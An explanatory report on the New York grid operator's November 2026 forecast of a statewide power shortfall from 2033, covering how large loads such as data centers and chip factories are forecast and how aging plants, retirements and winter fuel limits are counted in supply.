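# New York's forecast power shortfall and the part data centers play in it

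## What New York's grid operator announced in November 2026

The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) is the non-profit that runs New York State's high-voltage grid and wholesale electricity markets. On 18 November 2026 it announced that, from 2033, the state as a whole would not have enough power to meet its reliability rules. It forecast a shortfall of about 225 megawatts (MW) in 2033 and about 1,850 MW in 2036. The forecast comes from NYISO's 2026 Reliability Needs Assessment, a study done every two years to check whether the grid will meet its rules four to ten years ahead. NYISO expected demand to grow, partly because of new data centers and factories, and assumed that many old power plants will no longer be available.

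### What NYISO controls

NYISO's operators decide from minute to minute which power plants run and how much each produces. NYISO also runs the auctions in which generators sell electricity to utilities and other buyers, and it studies whether the grid will remain reliable in future years. It owns no power plants and cannot order anyone to build a power plant or a data center. Private developers build most new plants at their own financial risk, in response to market prices. The state's Public Service Commission, which regulates the utilities, is reviewing the terms on which very large customers connect to the grid.

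Other bodies set the standard against which NYISO tests the grid. According to Oil & Energy's *New York Electric Grid Faces Narrow Reliability Margin Heading Into Summer* (2026), the requirements come from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a continental and a northeastern reliability body, and the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC).

NYISO has the most power over owners who want to close a plant. Popa and Tawde (2026) gave two current cases in *Updates on NYISO's Comprehensive System Planning Process*. NYISO has designated the Gowanus and Narrows generators, old turbines on barges in Brooklyn, as necessary for reliability until May 2029. It has also told the owner of Danskammer, a plant in the Hudson Valley, not to close it before 15 January 2027 unless adequate replacements are in service first. NYISO can therefore keep an old plant running for a while, but it has no comparable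 way to get a new one built, and new supply matters most for a shortage seven to ten years away.

### Megawatts, peaks and reserves

A megawatt (MW) measures how fast electricity flows, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) measures how much has flowed over time. A data center that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 2,400 MWh in a day. A battery that holds 400 MWh can deliver 100 MW for four hours before it is empty, which is one reason a megawatt of one kind of supply may be worth less than a megawatt of another.

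Planners state shortfalls in megawatts because supply has to match demand at every instant. Spare power on a mild night in April doesn't help on a hot afternoon in July. The key figure is therefore peak demand, the highest level consumption reaches in a season or a year. New York's record peak, set on 19 July 2013, is 33,956 MW.

Beyond the supply needed to meet peak demand, NYISO must keep reserves ready in case a large plant or power line suddenly fails. These reserves must normally total 2,620 MW. In April, NYISO used these figures to calculate a simple margin for the summer of 2026.

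| Summer 2026, normal weather | MW |
|---|---|
| Available supply | 34,615 |
| Less forecast peak demand | 31,578 |
| Less reserves | 2,620 |
| Margin | 417 |

The remaining 417 MW, a little over 1% of peak demand, was the lowest margin in recent history, Oil & Energy reported. That margin assumed ordinary weather. NYISO calculated that a heatwave of three days or more with an average daily temperature of 95°F would turn it into a shortfall of 1,679 MW, or 3,370 MW if the average were 98°F.

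When the margin is negative, operators use emergency operating procedures before cutting off anyone's power. They buy emergency power from neighboring grids, lower the voltage slightly, ask industry and the public to use less, and let reserves run down. NYISO estimated that these steps could provide up to 3,166 MW in summer 2026. On these estimates, that would comfortably cover the shortfall in the 95-degree heatwave but leave the grid about 200 MW short in the 98-degree one.

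New York City can run short of power while plants near Buffalo have some to spare, because the transmission lines between parts of the state can carry only so much. NYISO divides the state into eleven load zones, lettered A to K, running roughly from Buffalo in the west to Long Island in the southeast. New York City is Zone J and Long Island is Zone K. "Downstate" usually means the city, Long Island and the lower Hudson Valley, and "upstate" means the rest. In NYISO's planning studies, however, "Lower Hudson Valley" covers Zones G to J, which include New York City.

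### The three Reliability Needs

NYISO dated the final assessment 17 November 2026 and publicized it the next day. In it NYISO identified three Reliability Needs, its formal term for forecast breaches of a reliability rule that it must then find a way to resolve. Headwaters Wire's *New York grid operator identifies statewide supply shortfall beginning in 2033* (2026) set them out:

- a statewide shortage of supply, beginning in 2033;
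- a shortage in New York City, beginning in 2032;
- a shortage in the Lower Hudson Valley, also beginning in 2032.

Both local shortages grow to nearly 2,000 MW by 2036. They overlap with each other and with the statewide shortage, so adding the three figures together would count some of the same need more than once. Based on their preliminary results, NYISO's planners said about 2,000 MW of extra supply in New York City would probably resolve all three.

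NYISO had already shown preliminary results to utilities, generators and other interested parties in July, with a statewide gap of about 200 MW in 2033 and more than 1,800 MW in 2036. Three days before the announcement, FingerLakes1.com's *Upstate growth and winter fuel risks add urgency to New York's power planning* (2026) reported on a later draft that had the same three shortages with the same starting years.

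The forecast shortfall made news because it was statewide. Walton (2026), in *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*, described it as the first statewide resource deficiency that New York has faced. Earlier forecast shortfalls were mostly downstate, according to the Post-Journal's *ISO projects statewide power shortfall for first time* (2026). In its previous assessment, from 2024, NYISO declared a need only in New York City, of 17 MW in the summer of 2033 and 97 MW a year later. That shortage was forecast to last just three hours on the peak day of 2034 (NYSRC, 2026).

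The statewide gap differs from a local shortage in kind as well as size. A local shortage can arise because the lines into an area are full, in which case a new line may fix it. Popa and Burrell (2026), in *2026 RNA*, the slides with NYISO's preliminary results, attributed the statewide gap to too little supply in the state as a whole. They took one zone at a time and calculated how much extra supply there would bring the whole state back within the rules. For 2033, they found that it would take about 225 MW in any of the ten zones from A to J, or about 200 MW on Long Island. If crowded lines had caused the gap, a new plant near Buffalo would have helped far less than one in Queens. Location matters more by 2036, when new supply in the westernmost zone could not close the gap by itself, but even then Popa and Burrell did not consider line limits inside the state a major contributor. New York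 therefore needs more supply or less demand, because moving its own power around better would not be enough to end the shortage.

### Why some headlines said 2032 and others 2033

NYISO's assessment forecast that two local shortages would begin in 2032 and a statewide one in 2033. CBS News' *New York's power grid operator warns of possible electricity shortfall by 2032* (2026) gave the earlier year, while the headline of Wooten's *'We all have reason to be worried'* (2026) gave the later one. The CBS story came from the network's New York City station and Wooten's from a station in Buffalo, so each audience got the year that applies to it. However, readers could mistake 2032 for the start of the statewide shortage.

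The July slides showed the New York City shortage beginning in 2031, but the final assessment has it beginning in 2032.

### Where the assessment sits among NYISO's reports

NYISO publishes three kinds of reliability study, and news stories do not always make clear which one they cover. The studies are part of a planning process that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves, according to the American Public Power Association.

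| Study | How often | Years it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Short-Term Assessment of Reliability | Every quarter | The next five, with most attention to the first three |
| Reliability Needs Assessment | Every two years | Years four to ten (2030 to 2036 in the 2026 edition) |
| Comprehensive Reliability Plan | Every two years, after the needs assessment | The next ten (2027 to 2036 in the coming edition) |

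The quarterly study covers near-term problems, such as an owner's notice that a plant will shut. It was the basis for keeping the Brooklyn barges and Danskammer open. Its warnings can sound more urgent than those of November 2026 because they concern the next few summers. In October 2025, for instance, NYISO found that New York City would be short of power every summer for the next five years unless projects then in the pipeline came into service.

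The needs assessment covers a longer period. NYISO declares a Reliability Need based only on the base case, a single set of assumptions about demand, power plants and transmission lines. It also runs other scenarios, but only for information. The November announcement starts a process that leads to a reliability plan, which explains how the grid is to stay reliable over ten years and includes any proposals to meet the needs.

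### An estimate for planning

The assessment does not predict a blackout on any date. FingerLakes1.com's *When data centers use power could shape New York's grid shortfall* (2026) made this point and called the statewide figures planning estimates. Many summaries left it out, though it is important because of how NYISO calculates the figures.

New York's rule allows a shortage on one day in ten years, on average. NYISO simulates the grid many times with different weather and breakdowns. The 225 MW is the extra supply, assuming it never failed, that would bring the 2033 grid back to that limit. Without that supply, the grid would be somewhat riskier than the rule permits, but it would still serve everyone on most days of 2033, and very likely on all of them.

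The forecast is also conditional. NYISO assumes that certain plants get built, that others close or wear out, and that particular customers arrive, and then projects what happens if no one takes further action. It does this early to prompt that action. If the shortfall never appears, it may be because the forecast was wrong or because the warning led people to prevent it.

The 225 MW figure for 2033 and the 417 MW margin for summer 2026 are calculated differently, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much conditions will worsen by 2033. The summer margin leaves the reserves untouched and counts no emergency measures. In the simulation behind the 2033 figure, NYISO counts a shortage only after operators have called on neighboring grids, lowered voltages and used up part of their reserves. Business Standard's *New York faces looming power shortage as data centre demand surges*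 (2026), a Bloomberg story, gives a common but misleading description of the 225 MW as the amount by which supply may fall short of demand plus required reserves.

### Data centers and the other causes

The Business Standard headline mentioned only data centers, but the first sentence of the story also cited New York's aging power plants. The Post-Journal editorial *ISO provides a six-year warning on power grid* (2026) called the shortage "an avoidable emergency" and blamed Democrats in state government for holding up gas projects and for passing a climate law with targets the state could not reach.

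NYISO's own account has several parts. Popa and Burrell singled out three factors in July as particularly influential:

- about 2,700 MW of new large loads by 2036, meaning very large customers that NYISO forecasts one by one;
- about 2,600 MW of old power plant capacity that NYISO assumes will be unavailable by then, although no owner has announced its retirement;
- the planned closure of 517 MW of small gas plants that belong to the New York Power Authority, a state-owned utility.

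Data centers make up about 1,700 MW of the first item, and factories the other 1,000 MW or so. The two supply-side items total more than 3,100 MW, so the loss of old plants accounts for more megawatts than the arrival of data centers. NYISO also assumed that the emergency power New York could draw from its neighbors would fall from 3,500 MW to 2,500 MW by 2036. In its annual report on the state of the grid, released in June, NYISO (2026) also named the electrification of buildings and transport as a source of rising demand.

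These totals do not show how much of the gap each cause accounts for. They add up to far more than the 1,850 MW gap, partly because NYISO also assumes that new supply will offset some of the loss. A megawatt of new demand also may not have the same effect in the simulation as a megawatt of lost supply. In one scenario, NYISO assumed that every new data center could cut its consumption at peak times, and the statewide gap for 2036 shrank to about 850 MW.

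## How demand from data centers and factories is forecast

NYISO forecasts most of New York's electricity demand statistically. It projects past consumption forward using expected population, economic growth and weather, as well as the heating systems and appliances people are likely to own. This works because no single home or shop affects the total much.

Data centers and chip factories don't fit the statistical forecast, because the historical record holds few of them and one site can use as much power as a small city. ESIG's *Forecasting for Large Loads* (2025), a guide from an association of grid specialists, describes forecasting as harder now than at any time in the past several decades and cites such customers as a reason. NYISO therefore forecasts large loads project by project and adds the result to its statistical forecast. The practice is still new. ISO New England's *ISO-NE establishes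 forecast framework for data centers, other 'large loads'* (2026) announced the first such forecast for that neighboring region.

### From a connection request to a forecast

A company planning a large site first contacts the local utility. National Grid, which serves much of upstate New York, gives these customers a rough, non-binding estimate of how the site would affect its lines. It reserves no capacity at that stage.

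If the site is big enough, the company then applies to NYISO and joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects that have asked to connect to the grid. The threshold is more than 10 MW for a site on lines of 115 kilovolts or above, and at least 80 MW for a site on lower-voltage lines (Gilbraith and Stuart, 2026, *Large Load FERC Show Cause Order*). The owner of a 60 MW data center on a lower-voltage line doesn't join the queue and deals only with the utility.

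NYISO's engineers next do an impact study to test whether the new site would endanger the high-voltage grid. The results are not binding. Potomac Economics, the independent market monitor that reviews NYISO's markets and planning, points out in its *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) that the study does not assess whether the state would have enough power for all the proposed sites together. If the company goes ahead, the utility works out what equipment the connection requires, and the two sign a contract to which NYISO is not a party.

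In May 2026 most projects were still near the start of this path, according to NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026).

| Stage reached by 1 May 2026 | Projects |
|---|---|
| NYISO's impact study not yet complete | 33 |
| Impact study approved | 14 |
| Utility's equipment study pending or in progress | 3 |
| Under construction | 1 |

Forecasters can't wait for all of these to finish. They decide case by case which projects are mature enough to count, how quickly each one's demand will grow, and how much it would be able and willing to cut its use when power is short. They can judge maturity by following a project's permits and construction. They have less evidence about flexibility, because most of the companies in the queue have said they don't intend to reduce consumption at peak times or build their own generators.

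A large site rarely needs all its power on the day it opens. A data center fills with servers over months or years, and a chip maker adds production lines in stages. Either may end up drawing less power than it requested, since companies have good reason to ask for more than they expect to need. *Power Trends* gives no standard timetable for this growth and no standard reduction for oversized requests, so an outsider can't check the assumptions used for any one site.

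According to the analyst firm Modo Energy (2026), large loads used 3.7 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a million MWh) in 2025, and as of February NYISO expected that to reach 15.1 TWh by 2030 and level off at 19.3 TWh by the mid-2030s. Nearly three-quarters of the growth would come in the first five years. Growth also levels off in NYISO's later 2026 update, with about 2,700 MW of new large loads by 2036 and 2,880 MW by 2040.

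The forecast 19.3 TWh a year is an average draw of about 2,200 MW. In *State of the Grid*, NYISO's chief executive put the baseline forecast of large-load demand at 2,567 MW in the summer of 2035 (Dewey, 2026). If the two figures cover the same sites, NYISO assumed that their average draw would be about 86% of their summer peak. New York as a whole averaged about 55% of its peak in 2025. Large loads would therefore add nearly as much demand on a mild night as on the hottest afternoon, and about as much in winter as in summer.

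### A 14,000 MW queue and a 2,700 MW forecast

The queue has grown more than tenfold since 2022.

| Date | Projects | Total requested (MW) | Average per project (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 1,045 | 174 |
| May 2026 | 51 | 12,670 | 248 |
| September 2026 | 53 | More than 14,000 | More than 264 |

The September total equals about 44% of NYISO's statewide peak demand forecast for summer 2026. Between May and September, the total rose by more than 1,300 MW while the number of projects rose by only two. Either some new requests were very large, companies already in the queue asked for more, or bigger projects replaced small ones.

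The 2,700 MW of new large loads in the base case is about 19% of the September queue. The true share is probably a little lower, because NYISO's forecast also includes some demand from projects outside the queue. The 2,700 MW includes 1,700 MW for data centers, a category that covers computing facilities in general. The proposals include cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud computing as well as sites for AI.

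The 19% accounts for at least three things: projects that NYISO expects to fail, projects that will use less power than they requested, and projects that will still be growing in 2036. It is therefore not the chance that a typical project gets built. A forecaster could reach the same total by counting a few projects in full or many at a fraction of their size.

Companies applied for more than 8,000 MW in 2025 alone, but NYISO's baseline forecast rose only from 2,567 MW by 2035 to about 2,700 MW by 2036. This suggests that the forecasters give a new request little weight until its project makes progress.

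Still, the market monitor found that only about 500 MW of large loads, mostly cryptocurrency mines, entered service in New York in the past decade. NYISO assumes 2,700 MW in the next one, more than five times as much. The record may be a poor guide, since few companies wanted to build AI data centers before the 2020s, but it also leaves NYISO with hardly any finished projects of this kind on which to test its discounts.

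### Which projects, and why upstate

Most of the large sites are proposed for upstate New York, according to *Upstate growth and winter fuel risks add urgency to New York's power planning*, a FingerLakes1.com article on NYISO's draft assessment. In the best-known factory project, Micron plans to build up to four memory-chip factories in Clay, near Syracuse, over about twenty years. It announced the plans in 2022 and broke ground in January 2026. TeraWulf's Lake Mariner computing campus is on the grounds of a former coal power station on Lake Ontario, northeast of Buffalo. TeraWulf began mining bitcoin there in 2022 and has since leased space for AI computing.

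Power supply is probably a large part of the reason for choosing upstate. Zones A to E, which cover the west, center and north of the state, have all of New York's nuclear capacity and more than 90% of its conventional hydropower. A comparison of *Power Trends* with the 2027–28 demand forecast in *2026 Gold Book Load Forecast Update* (Sealander, 2026) shows that these zones also have far more generating capacity than they need.

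| | Zones A to E | Zones F to K (Albany to Long Island) |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity, summer 2026 | 14,406 MW | 23,014 MW |
| Forecast demand at the statewide peak, 2027–28 | 9,505 MW | 22,520 MW |

Generating capacity can overstate the power available when demand is highest, because it includes wind farms that may be still at the time. Even by this measure, capacity in the east and south of the state barely exceeds peak demand, before any allowance for breakdowns. Upstate also has cheaper land and cooler weather, which helps keep servers from overheating.

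Much of the spare power upstate flows south to New York City and its suburbs when the transmission lines have capacity. A data center near Syracuse that uses 200 MW of it leaves 200 MW less for everyone else, which helps explain how upstate projects can contribute to a statewide shortage.

A new site can also strain nearby equipment. In the preliminary results of July 2026, Popa and Burrell found that two transformers, at Oakdale and West Haverstraw, would be overloaded at peak times by summer 2031. They attributed the overloads mainly to large loads, together with other planned changes to the grid.

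### Heating, vehicles and rooftop solar

The rest of the forecast comes from NYISO's annual report on load and capacity, known as the Gold Book. *2026 Gold Book Forecast Graphs* (2026) sets out the assumptions. In the baseline, New York's population falls from 19.9 million in 2025 to 18.5 million in 2050, while the economy grows by 1.4% a year and average temperatures rise by about 0.7°F per decade. More efficient buildings and appliances hold demand down considerably.

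Rooftop and community solar panels also reduce demand on the grid. New York had about 7,590 MW of them at the end of 2025. They help most around midday in summer and do little on winter evenings. Households with rooftop panels still need the grid after sunset, so each extra panel does less to lower the day's peak demand as that peak moves later.

Electric heating and electric vehicles are expected to raise demand. About 16% of homes used electricity as their main source of heat in 2025, and NYISO expects roughly half to do so by 2050. It also expects about 4 million electric cars, trucks and buses in New York by 2040. Charging need not raise the summer peak by much, because most of it happens overnight, between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m. according to Modo Energy. Heating is harder to shift to other hours because people want it most on the coldest mornings and evenings.

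This is why NYISO expects the winter peak eventually to overtake the summer peak. Most homes that will ever have air conditioning already have it, so summer demand has less room to grow. Summer is still well ahead for now, with a 2027–28 forecast of 32,024 MW, compared with 25,254 MW in winter. The summer forecast is 376 MW higher than the one NYISO used for the previous year's study, and the winter forecast is 732 MW higher. Dewey warned that winter demand could rise by as much as 1,200 MW a year by 2030.

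Data centers and factories account for much of the growth in forecast demand over the next few years, while electric heating and vehicles matter more later. NYISO expects winter to account for about 40% of the statewide risk of a shortage by 2036, even though peak demand is much higher in summer today. Electrification is one reason, and fuel supply is the other, because gas plants can struggle to get fuel when homes need it for heating.

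### NYISO's lower and higher forecasts

NYISO publishes a lower and a higher forecast alongside the baseline.

| Assumption | Lower | Baseline | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles in 2040 | About 2 million | About 4 million | About 5 million |
| Homes heated mainly by electricity in 2050 | About 30% | About 50% | About 60% |
| Average economic growth per year | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Population in 2050 | 17.9 million | 18.5 million | 19.7 million |
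| Large loads | Less growth than in the baseline | Selected projects | Additional projects |

For vehicles and heating, the baseline is much closer to the higher forecast than to the lower one. If New Yorkers adopt heat pumps and electric cars slowly, demand could fall further below the baseline than it would rise above it if they adopted them quickly. The lower forecast also assumes that more drivers charge outside peak hours.

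The three forecasts cover only part of the uncertainty in future demand. All three use the same assumptions about rising temperatures, energy efficiency, rooftop solar and home batteries, so none of them shows what happens if solar construction slows or summers warm faster than expected. The summer peaks also assume close to average weather, and a severe heatwave would push demand above the forecast peak in any of the three.

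Dewey compared NYISO's earlier baseline forecast for large loads, 2,567 MW by 2035, with other scenarios of more than 4,000 MW. The difference of over 1,400 MW comes from a few dozen decisions by companies and is more than six times the 225 MW statewide shortfall forecast for 2033.

### How the forecast could be too high

Some of the projects in the queue may never be built. A developer can seek power in several places at once and build only where it arrives first, so one future data center may appear as several requests. Other developers apply before they have a customer or financing. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission suggested that NYISO charge nonrefundable application fees and require more proof of readiness at each stage. It also suggested that companies might have to disclose similar requests made for the same customer, Gilbraith and Stuart reported. In comments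 to the Commission, NYISO (2025) listed changes it had already made: clearer rules on the information applicants must submit, studies of projects in groups, and more detailed terms for deposits and deadlines.

Duplicate requests inflate the queue far more than the forecast, because NYISO leaves most requests out of the forecast, but they could still distort it. If a company has made progress on sites in both New York and Pennsylvania, forecasters in each state might reasonably count the one in their own. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that such errors are common. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) found that utilities' five-year forecasts of growth in US peak demand had risen from 24,000 MW to 166,000 MW in three years, and concluded that the data center part was probably overstated. PJM, the grid operator for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and much of the region to their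 west and south, lowered its near-term forecast in January 2026, partly because of better vetting of data centers and other large loads, according to the American Public Power Association.

Real projects can also be late. Micron first planned to start building in 2024 but broke ground about two years later. If a factory expected in 2032 opens in 2035 instead, the forecast is too high for the years in between but unchanged for 2035. Such a delay matters a good deal for 2033, when the forecast gap is small. The average project in the May queue asked for 248 MW, so delaying one that size could nearly close the 2033 gap, if the base case included it at full size. The 2036 gap is far larger, so any single project affects it much less.

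### How it could be too low

The base case leaves out more than 11,000 MW of requests in the queue, which NYISO does not expect to be in service by 2036. If companies built only a tenth of that, demand would be more than 1,100 MW higher than forecast. The 51 projects in the May queue were all seeking to connect by 2030, so their owners, at least, believe they can be ready by then.

The main worry is speed, as data centers can come online far faster than new power supply, according to Dewey. High prices normally deter some buyers during a shortage, but the market monitor thinks companies may keep building data centers even when prices are high enough to signal that the state is short of power. Electricity is only one of a data center's costs, and a company racing to offer AI services may accept a high bill to open a year sooner. NYISO can neither refuse a connection nor order a power plant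 to be built, so the first firm sign of a surge in demand might be construction at a site that the forecast left out.

Existing customers can surprise forecasters too. A cryptocurrency mine can usually switch off for a few hours when power is scarce, losing little more than the income from those hours. If its owner converts it to another kind of computing, as TeraWulf has done with part of Lake Mariner, the site's own customers may expect it to run without interruption. Its peak demand might not change, but the grid operator could no longer count on it to use less power during a shortage. The market monitor warned that a mine could make such a change without a new study of how it would affect reliability.

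If NYISO leaves uncertain projects out of the base case, the state may find out too late that it needs more supply. But including them may leave customers paying for power plants to serve data centers that never open, which is why the market monitor objects to planning for speculative projects in advance.

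## How the available supply is counted

NYISO has to make similar judgments about supply. It starts with the power plants running today, adds the proposed ones it expects to open and subtracts those it expects to lose. It then decides how much power it can count on from outside the state. The table gives its main choices. The total for planned retirements comes from the final assessment, and the other figures come from the preliminary base case that Popa and Burrell presented in July 2026.

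| Item | NYISO's assumption | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| New solar, wind and storage | Adds about 6,200 MW | As projects open |
| Planned retirements | Subtracts 1,471 MW | As plants close |
| Aging generation risk | Subtracts about 2,600 MW by 2036 | 2032 to 2036 |
| Gas plants without firm fuel | Subtracts about 5,400 MW | Winter peaks only |
| Emergency help from neighbors | Falls from 3,500 MW to 2,500 MW | 100 MW less each year |
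| Champlain Hudson line from Quebec | 1,250 MW in summer, none in winter | Every year from 2030 to 2036 |

Adding up the rows would give a meaningless total, because two of them depend on the season and 100 MW of solar panels does far less to prevent a shortage than 100 MW of gas turbines with fuel on site.

### Gains and losses since 2019

New York has lost 4,400 MW of generating capacity since 2019 and gained 2,900 MW from new plants and upgrades, by NYISO's count. The biggest loss was Indian Point, a nuclear station of about 2,000 MW north of New York City, which closed in two stages in 2020 and 2021. Most of the new capacity is wind and solar upstate. The 2,900 MW excludes nearly 6,000 MW of rooftop and community solar, which NYISO treats as a reduction in demand.

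The net loss of 1,500 MW understates the change, because Indian Point could run day and night in any weather and most of the new plants can't. There is no sign that this will reverse in the next few years. NYSRC's *2027 2028 IRM PBC Assumptions Matrix* (2026), which lists the inputs to a separate study of how much spare capacity the state needs, includes no new fuel-burning plants and 504 MW of closures and removals, up from 114 MW in the previous year's version.

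### Which new plants count

A proposed power plant enters the base case only if it passes the inclusion rules in NYISO's planning manual, which are based on the project's progress through grid connection studies and state approval of its site. NYISO now studies proposed plants in groups, and in April 2026 it proposed updating the rules to match (Altman, 2026, *Reliability Planning Process Reforms*). If a project qualifies after NYISO has settled its assumptions but could materially change the result, NYISO can still take it into account before declaring a Reliability Need.

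Problems with permits, financing or the choice of site can still delay a plant that passes these tests. In its 2025 plan, NYISO also blamed public policies, supply chain problems and the rising cost of equipment for making new supply hard to develop, Smart Cities Dive reported. The base case is fairly optimistic about how quickly New York will add supply. Its 6,200 MW is more than twice what the state has added since 2019, and even spread over ten years it comes to about 620 MW a year, compared with roughly 400 MW a year recently.

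The new plants may not supply their full capacity when it is most needed. During a three-day heatwave in June 2025, when demand was the highest since 2016, wind output dropped sharply at the peak. In the winter storm of January 2026, snow covered solar panels and wind output fluctuated. Batteries have to recharge, which is difficult if a shortage lasts for days.

### Planned retirements

The 1,471 MW of planned retirements in the final assessment includes 517 MW of small gas plants owned by the New York Power Authority, Headwaters Wire reported. The plants date from 2001 and are due to close because of a state law rather than their age. The Build Public Renewables Act of 2023 requires the authority to stop generating at them by the end of 2030. The law exempts plants that the grid needs for reliability, and NYISO has urged the state to keep or replace the authority's plants, according to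 Utility Dive. The closures are therefore less certain than a fixed deduction implies. If the state used the exemption for all seven plants, most of the 517 MW would presumably be counted as supply again.

Another state policy, the Peaker Rule of 2019, limits emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, from old gas turbines that run mainly when demand is high. NYISO found that in the June 2025 heatwave, old turbines produced about 2.5% of the energy but 28% of the nitrogen oxides from New York City's power plants. The rule lets NYISO keep a turbine in service for a limited time if the grid depends on it. The May 2029 end date for the Brooklyn barges comes from this time limit, according to NYISO's *2025 Q3 Short Term Reliability Process Report*.

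Small closures can cause a shortfall in a region with few alternatives. According to Popa and Tawde, NYISO found in a 2025 quarterly study that Long Island would fall short from summer 2027, mainly because of the closure of gas turbines at Pinelawn and Far Rockaway.

### The aging generation rule

NYISO makes its largest year-round deduction for plants whose owners have not announced a closure. According to the National Law Review, fuel-burning plants more than 50 years old make up a quarter of the state's generating capacity, and those in New York City average 65 years old. Owners normally have to give only about a year's notice before closing a plant, so if NYISO waited for notices, its plans for 2036 would assume that nearly every old plant was still running.

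The method comes from NYISO's *2025-2034 Comprehensive Reliability Plan*, published in late 2025. There NYISO used it only in scenarios, and the plan declared no Reliability Need. NYISO then moved the method into the base case for 2026, which gave it a part in deciding whether a need exists. The calculation has three steps:

1. From federal records of US power plants, NYISO works out the age by which 95% of the capacity of each type had retired. It counts any New York unit younger than this threshold in full.
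2. From the same records, it estimates the annual risk of retirement at each age. This is the capacity that retired at that age divided by the capacity that had survived until then. NYISO smooths the results so that the risk never falls as a unit gets older.
3. It combines the annual risks to get the probability that a unit will have retired by a given year, and subtracts that share of the unit's capacity.

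If a unit's annual risks of retirement are h₁, h₂ and so on, the probability that it retires within t years is 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ). A 100 MW unit with a 60% probability of having retired counts as 40 MW. NYISO thus reduces the capacity it counts for every very old unit, without assuming that any particular one closes. The 2,600 MW is an average over possible futures, and the real loss could be well above or below it.

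The threshold depends on the type of plant. The 2025 version used the ages in the middle column below.

| Type of plant | Age by which 90% had retired | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas steam turbine | 68 | 70 | 75 |
| Gas combustion turbine | 55 | 57 | 60 |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 65 | 67 | 76 |
| Gas internal combustion engine | 70 | 72 | 79 |
| Oil-fired plant | 60 | 64 | 75 |

Gas steam turbines, which boil water and use the steam to drive a turbine, made up 91% of the nearly 3,000 MW deducted in the 2025 calculation for 2034. Many of New York's date from the 1950s and 1960s. New York City accounted for 1,760 MW of the total deduction and Long Island for 748 MW, so the rule mainly reduces the supply counted in the parts of the state with the least capacity to spare.

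NYISO applies the rule only in years six to ten of the study (2032 to 2036), but the risk builds up from the first year, so a unit can lose a large part of its capacity at once. NYISO's example from 2025 was a 100 MW steam turbine that turns 70 in 2030. It counted in full in 2029 and then lost 43 MW in a single year. In the 2026 study, a unit already past the threshold counts in full in 2031 and takes its first deduction in 2032, the year both local shortages begin.

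The 2025 example also contains a small arithmetic error. Its annual risks rise from 9% to 11%, which under NYISO's formula gives a 61% probability of retirement by 2034, not the published 72%. The error may be limited to the example, but a similar one in the full calculation would make the deduction too large.

NYISO tries to avoid counting the same loss twice. It makes no further deduction for a unit's age if the unit has already broken down in a simulation run, or if it is a gas plant that NYISO already assumes has no fuel in winter.

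### Should plants with no closing date count in full?

The best evidence for the rule is the condition of the old plants. In *How to Keep the Damn Lights ON* (LeeVanSchaick, 2026), the market monitor looked at 12,000 MW of fossil-fuel units at least 40 years old. They produced 84% more electricity in 2025 than in 2019, and their time out of service rose by 29%, to an average of 2,285 hours, or about a quarter of the year. Owners are also running nearly 2,000 MW of conventional plants in what LeeVanSchaick called "harvest mode", which means they spend little on maintenance and try to run the plants only when demand is highest. These owners are collecting the money they can still make from the plants and may not pay for major repairs.

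Yet the market monitor also made the main argument against the method. In *MMU Comments on the NYISO's 2025-2034 Comprehensive Reliability Plan*, Patton, LeeVanSchaick and Coscia (2025) pointed out that most US plants in the records closed because they were losing money or couldn't meet environmental rules, and that few had worn out. If New York runs short of power, owners will be paid more to keep plants available and will have more reason to repair them, so NYISO would be forecasting closures under conditions that discourage them.

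Old steam turbines have retired more slowly in New York than in the country as a whole. In 2005 the state had 4,700 MW of gas and oil steam turbines that were at least 40 years old, and 83% of that capacity was still in service in 2025. Nationally, more than two-thirds of similar units retired between the ages of 40 and 60. That is a loss of about 0.9% a year in New York and more than 5% a year nationally. The comparison is rough because some of New York's units were already well over 40 in 2005, but their greater age makes their survival more striking.

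NYISO acknowledged that New York's plants may not face the same pressures as those elsewhere, and said it chose the 95% threshold mainly to avoid forecasting too many retirements. The threshold excludes younger units, but NYISO still uses the national record to estimate the annual risk of retirement for every unit past it. Very few plants get that old, so the estimates are least reliable at the ages where NYISO applies them.

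A turbine that kept running from age 45 to 65 may still fail before it reaches 85. Higher payments can fund a new boiler, but they can't guarantee that parts and skilled workers will be available, or that the owner will think the repair worthwhile if state policy may close the plant a few years later. Patton and colleagues agreed that it is useful to plan for unexpected failures. They also said that the outage rates used in the capacity market, where NYISO pays owners to have plants available, probably understate the risk of breakdowns. In the June 2025 heatwave, far more capacity was unavailable than those rates implied.

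Some deduction for age is therefore reasonable, but 2,600 MW is probably too high if owners can expect to earn more as supply tightens. Patton and colleagues warned that too large a deduction could lead NYISO to sign special contracts for capacity that the state doesn't need. The surplus would push down payments to every other plant, and some of those plants might then close, making the forecast come true. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objected to the 2025 plan for different reasons, challenging its methodology and opposing its call for more gas plants.

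### Gas plants in winter

Many New York gas plants have no firm fuel contract, which would guarantee them pipeline space even on the coldest days. They buy gas when others don't need it. That works well in summer, but in a cold spell the utilities that supply gas for heating may use all the space they have reserved. NYISO therefore assumes that about 5,400 MW of gas plants, equal to about a seventh of the state's summer generating capacity, can't run at the winter peak. Most of them are in eastern New York, according to the FingerLakes1.com article *Upstate growth and winter fuel risks add urgency*.

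Plants that can switch from gas to oil still count, as long as they have oil. A long cold spell can drain their tanks faster than trucks and barges refill them. In October 2026, NYISO was concerned that East Coast stocks of distillate, the type of oil many of these plants burn, were below normal.

Winter Storm Fern tested these arrangements in late January and early February 2026, bringing several days of extreme cold and 10 to 18 inches of snow. Heating raised demand for both electricity and gas, gas for power plants ran short, and plant owners turned to oil. Operators also relied on imports and other measures to balance supply and demand. Some plants on Long Island had spare power but couldn't send it to the rest of downstate because the lines were full, so operators had to use more expensive plants elsewhere. The planned Propel NY line would ease that constraint.

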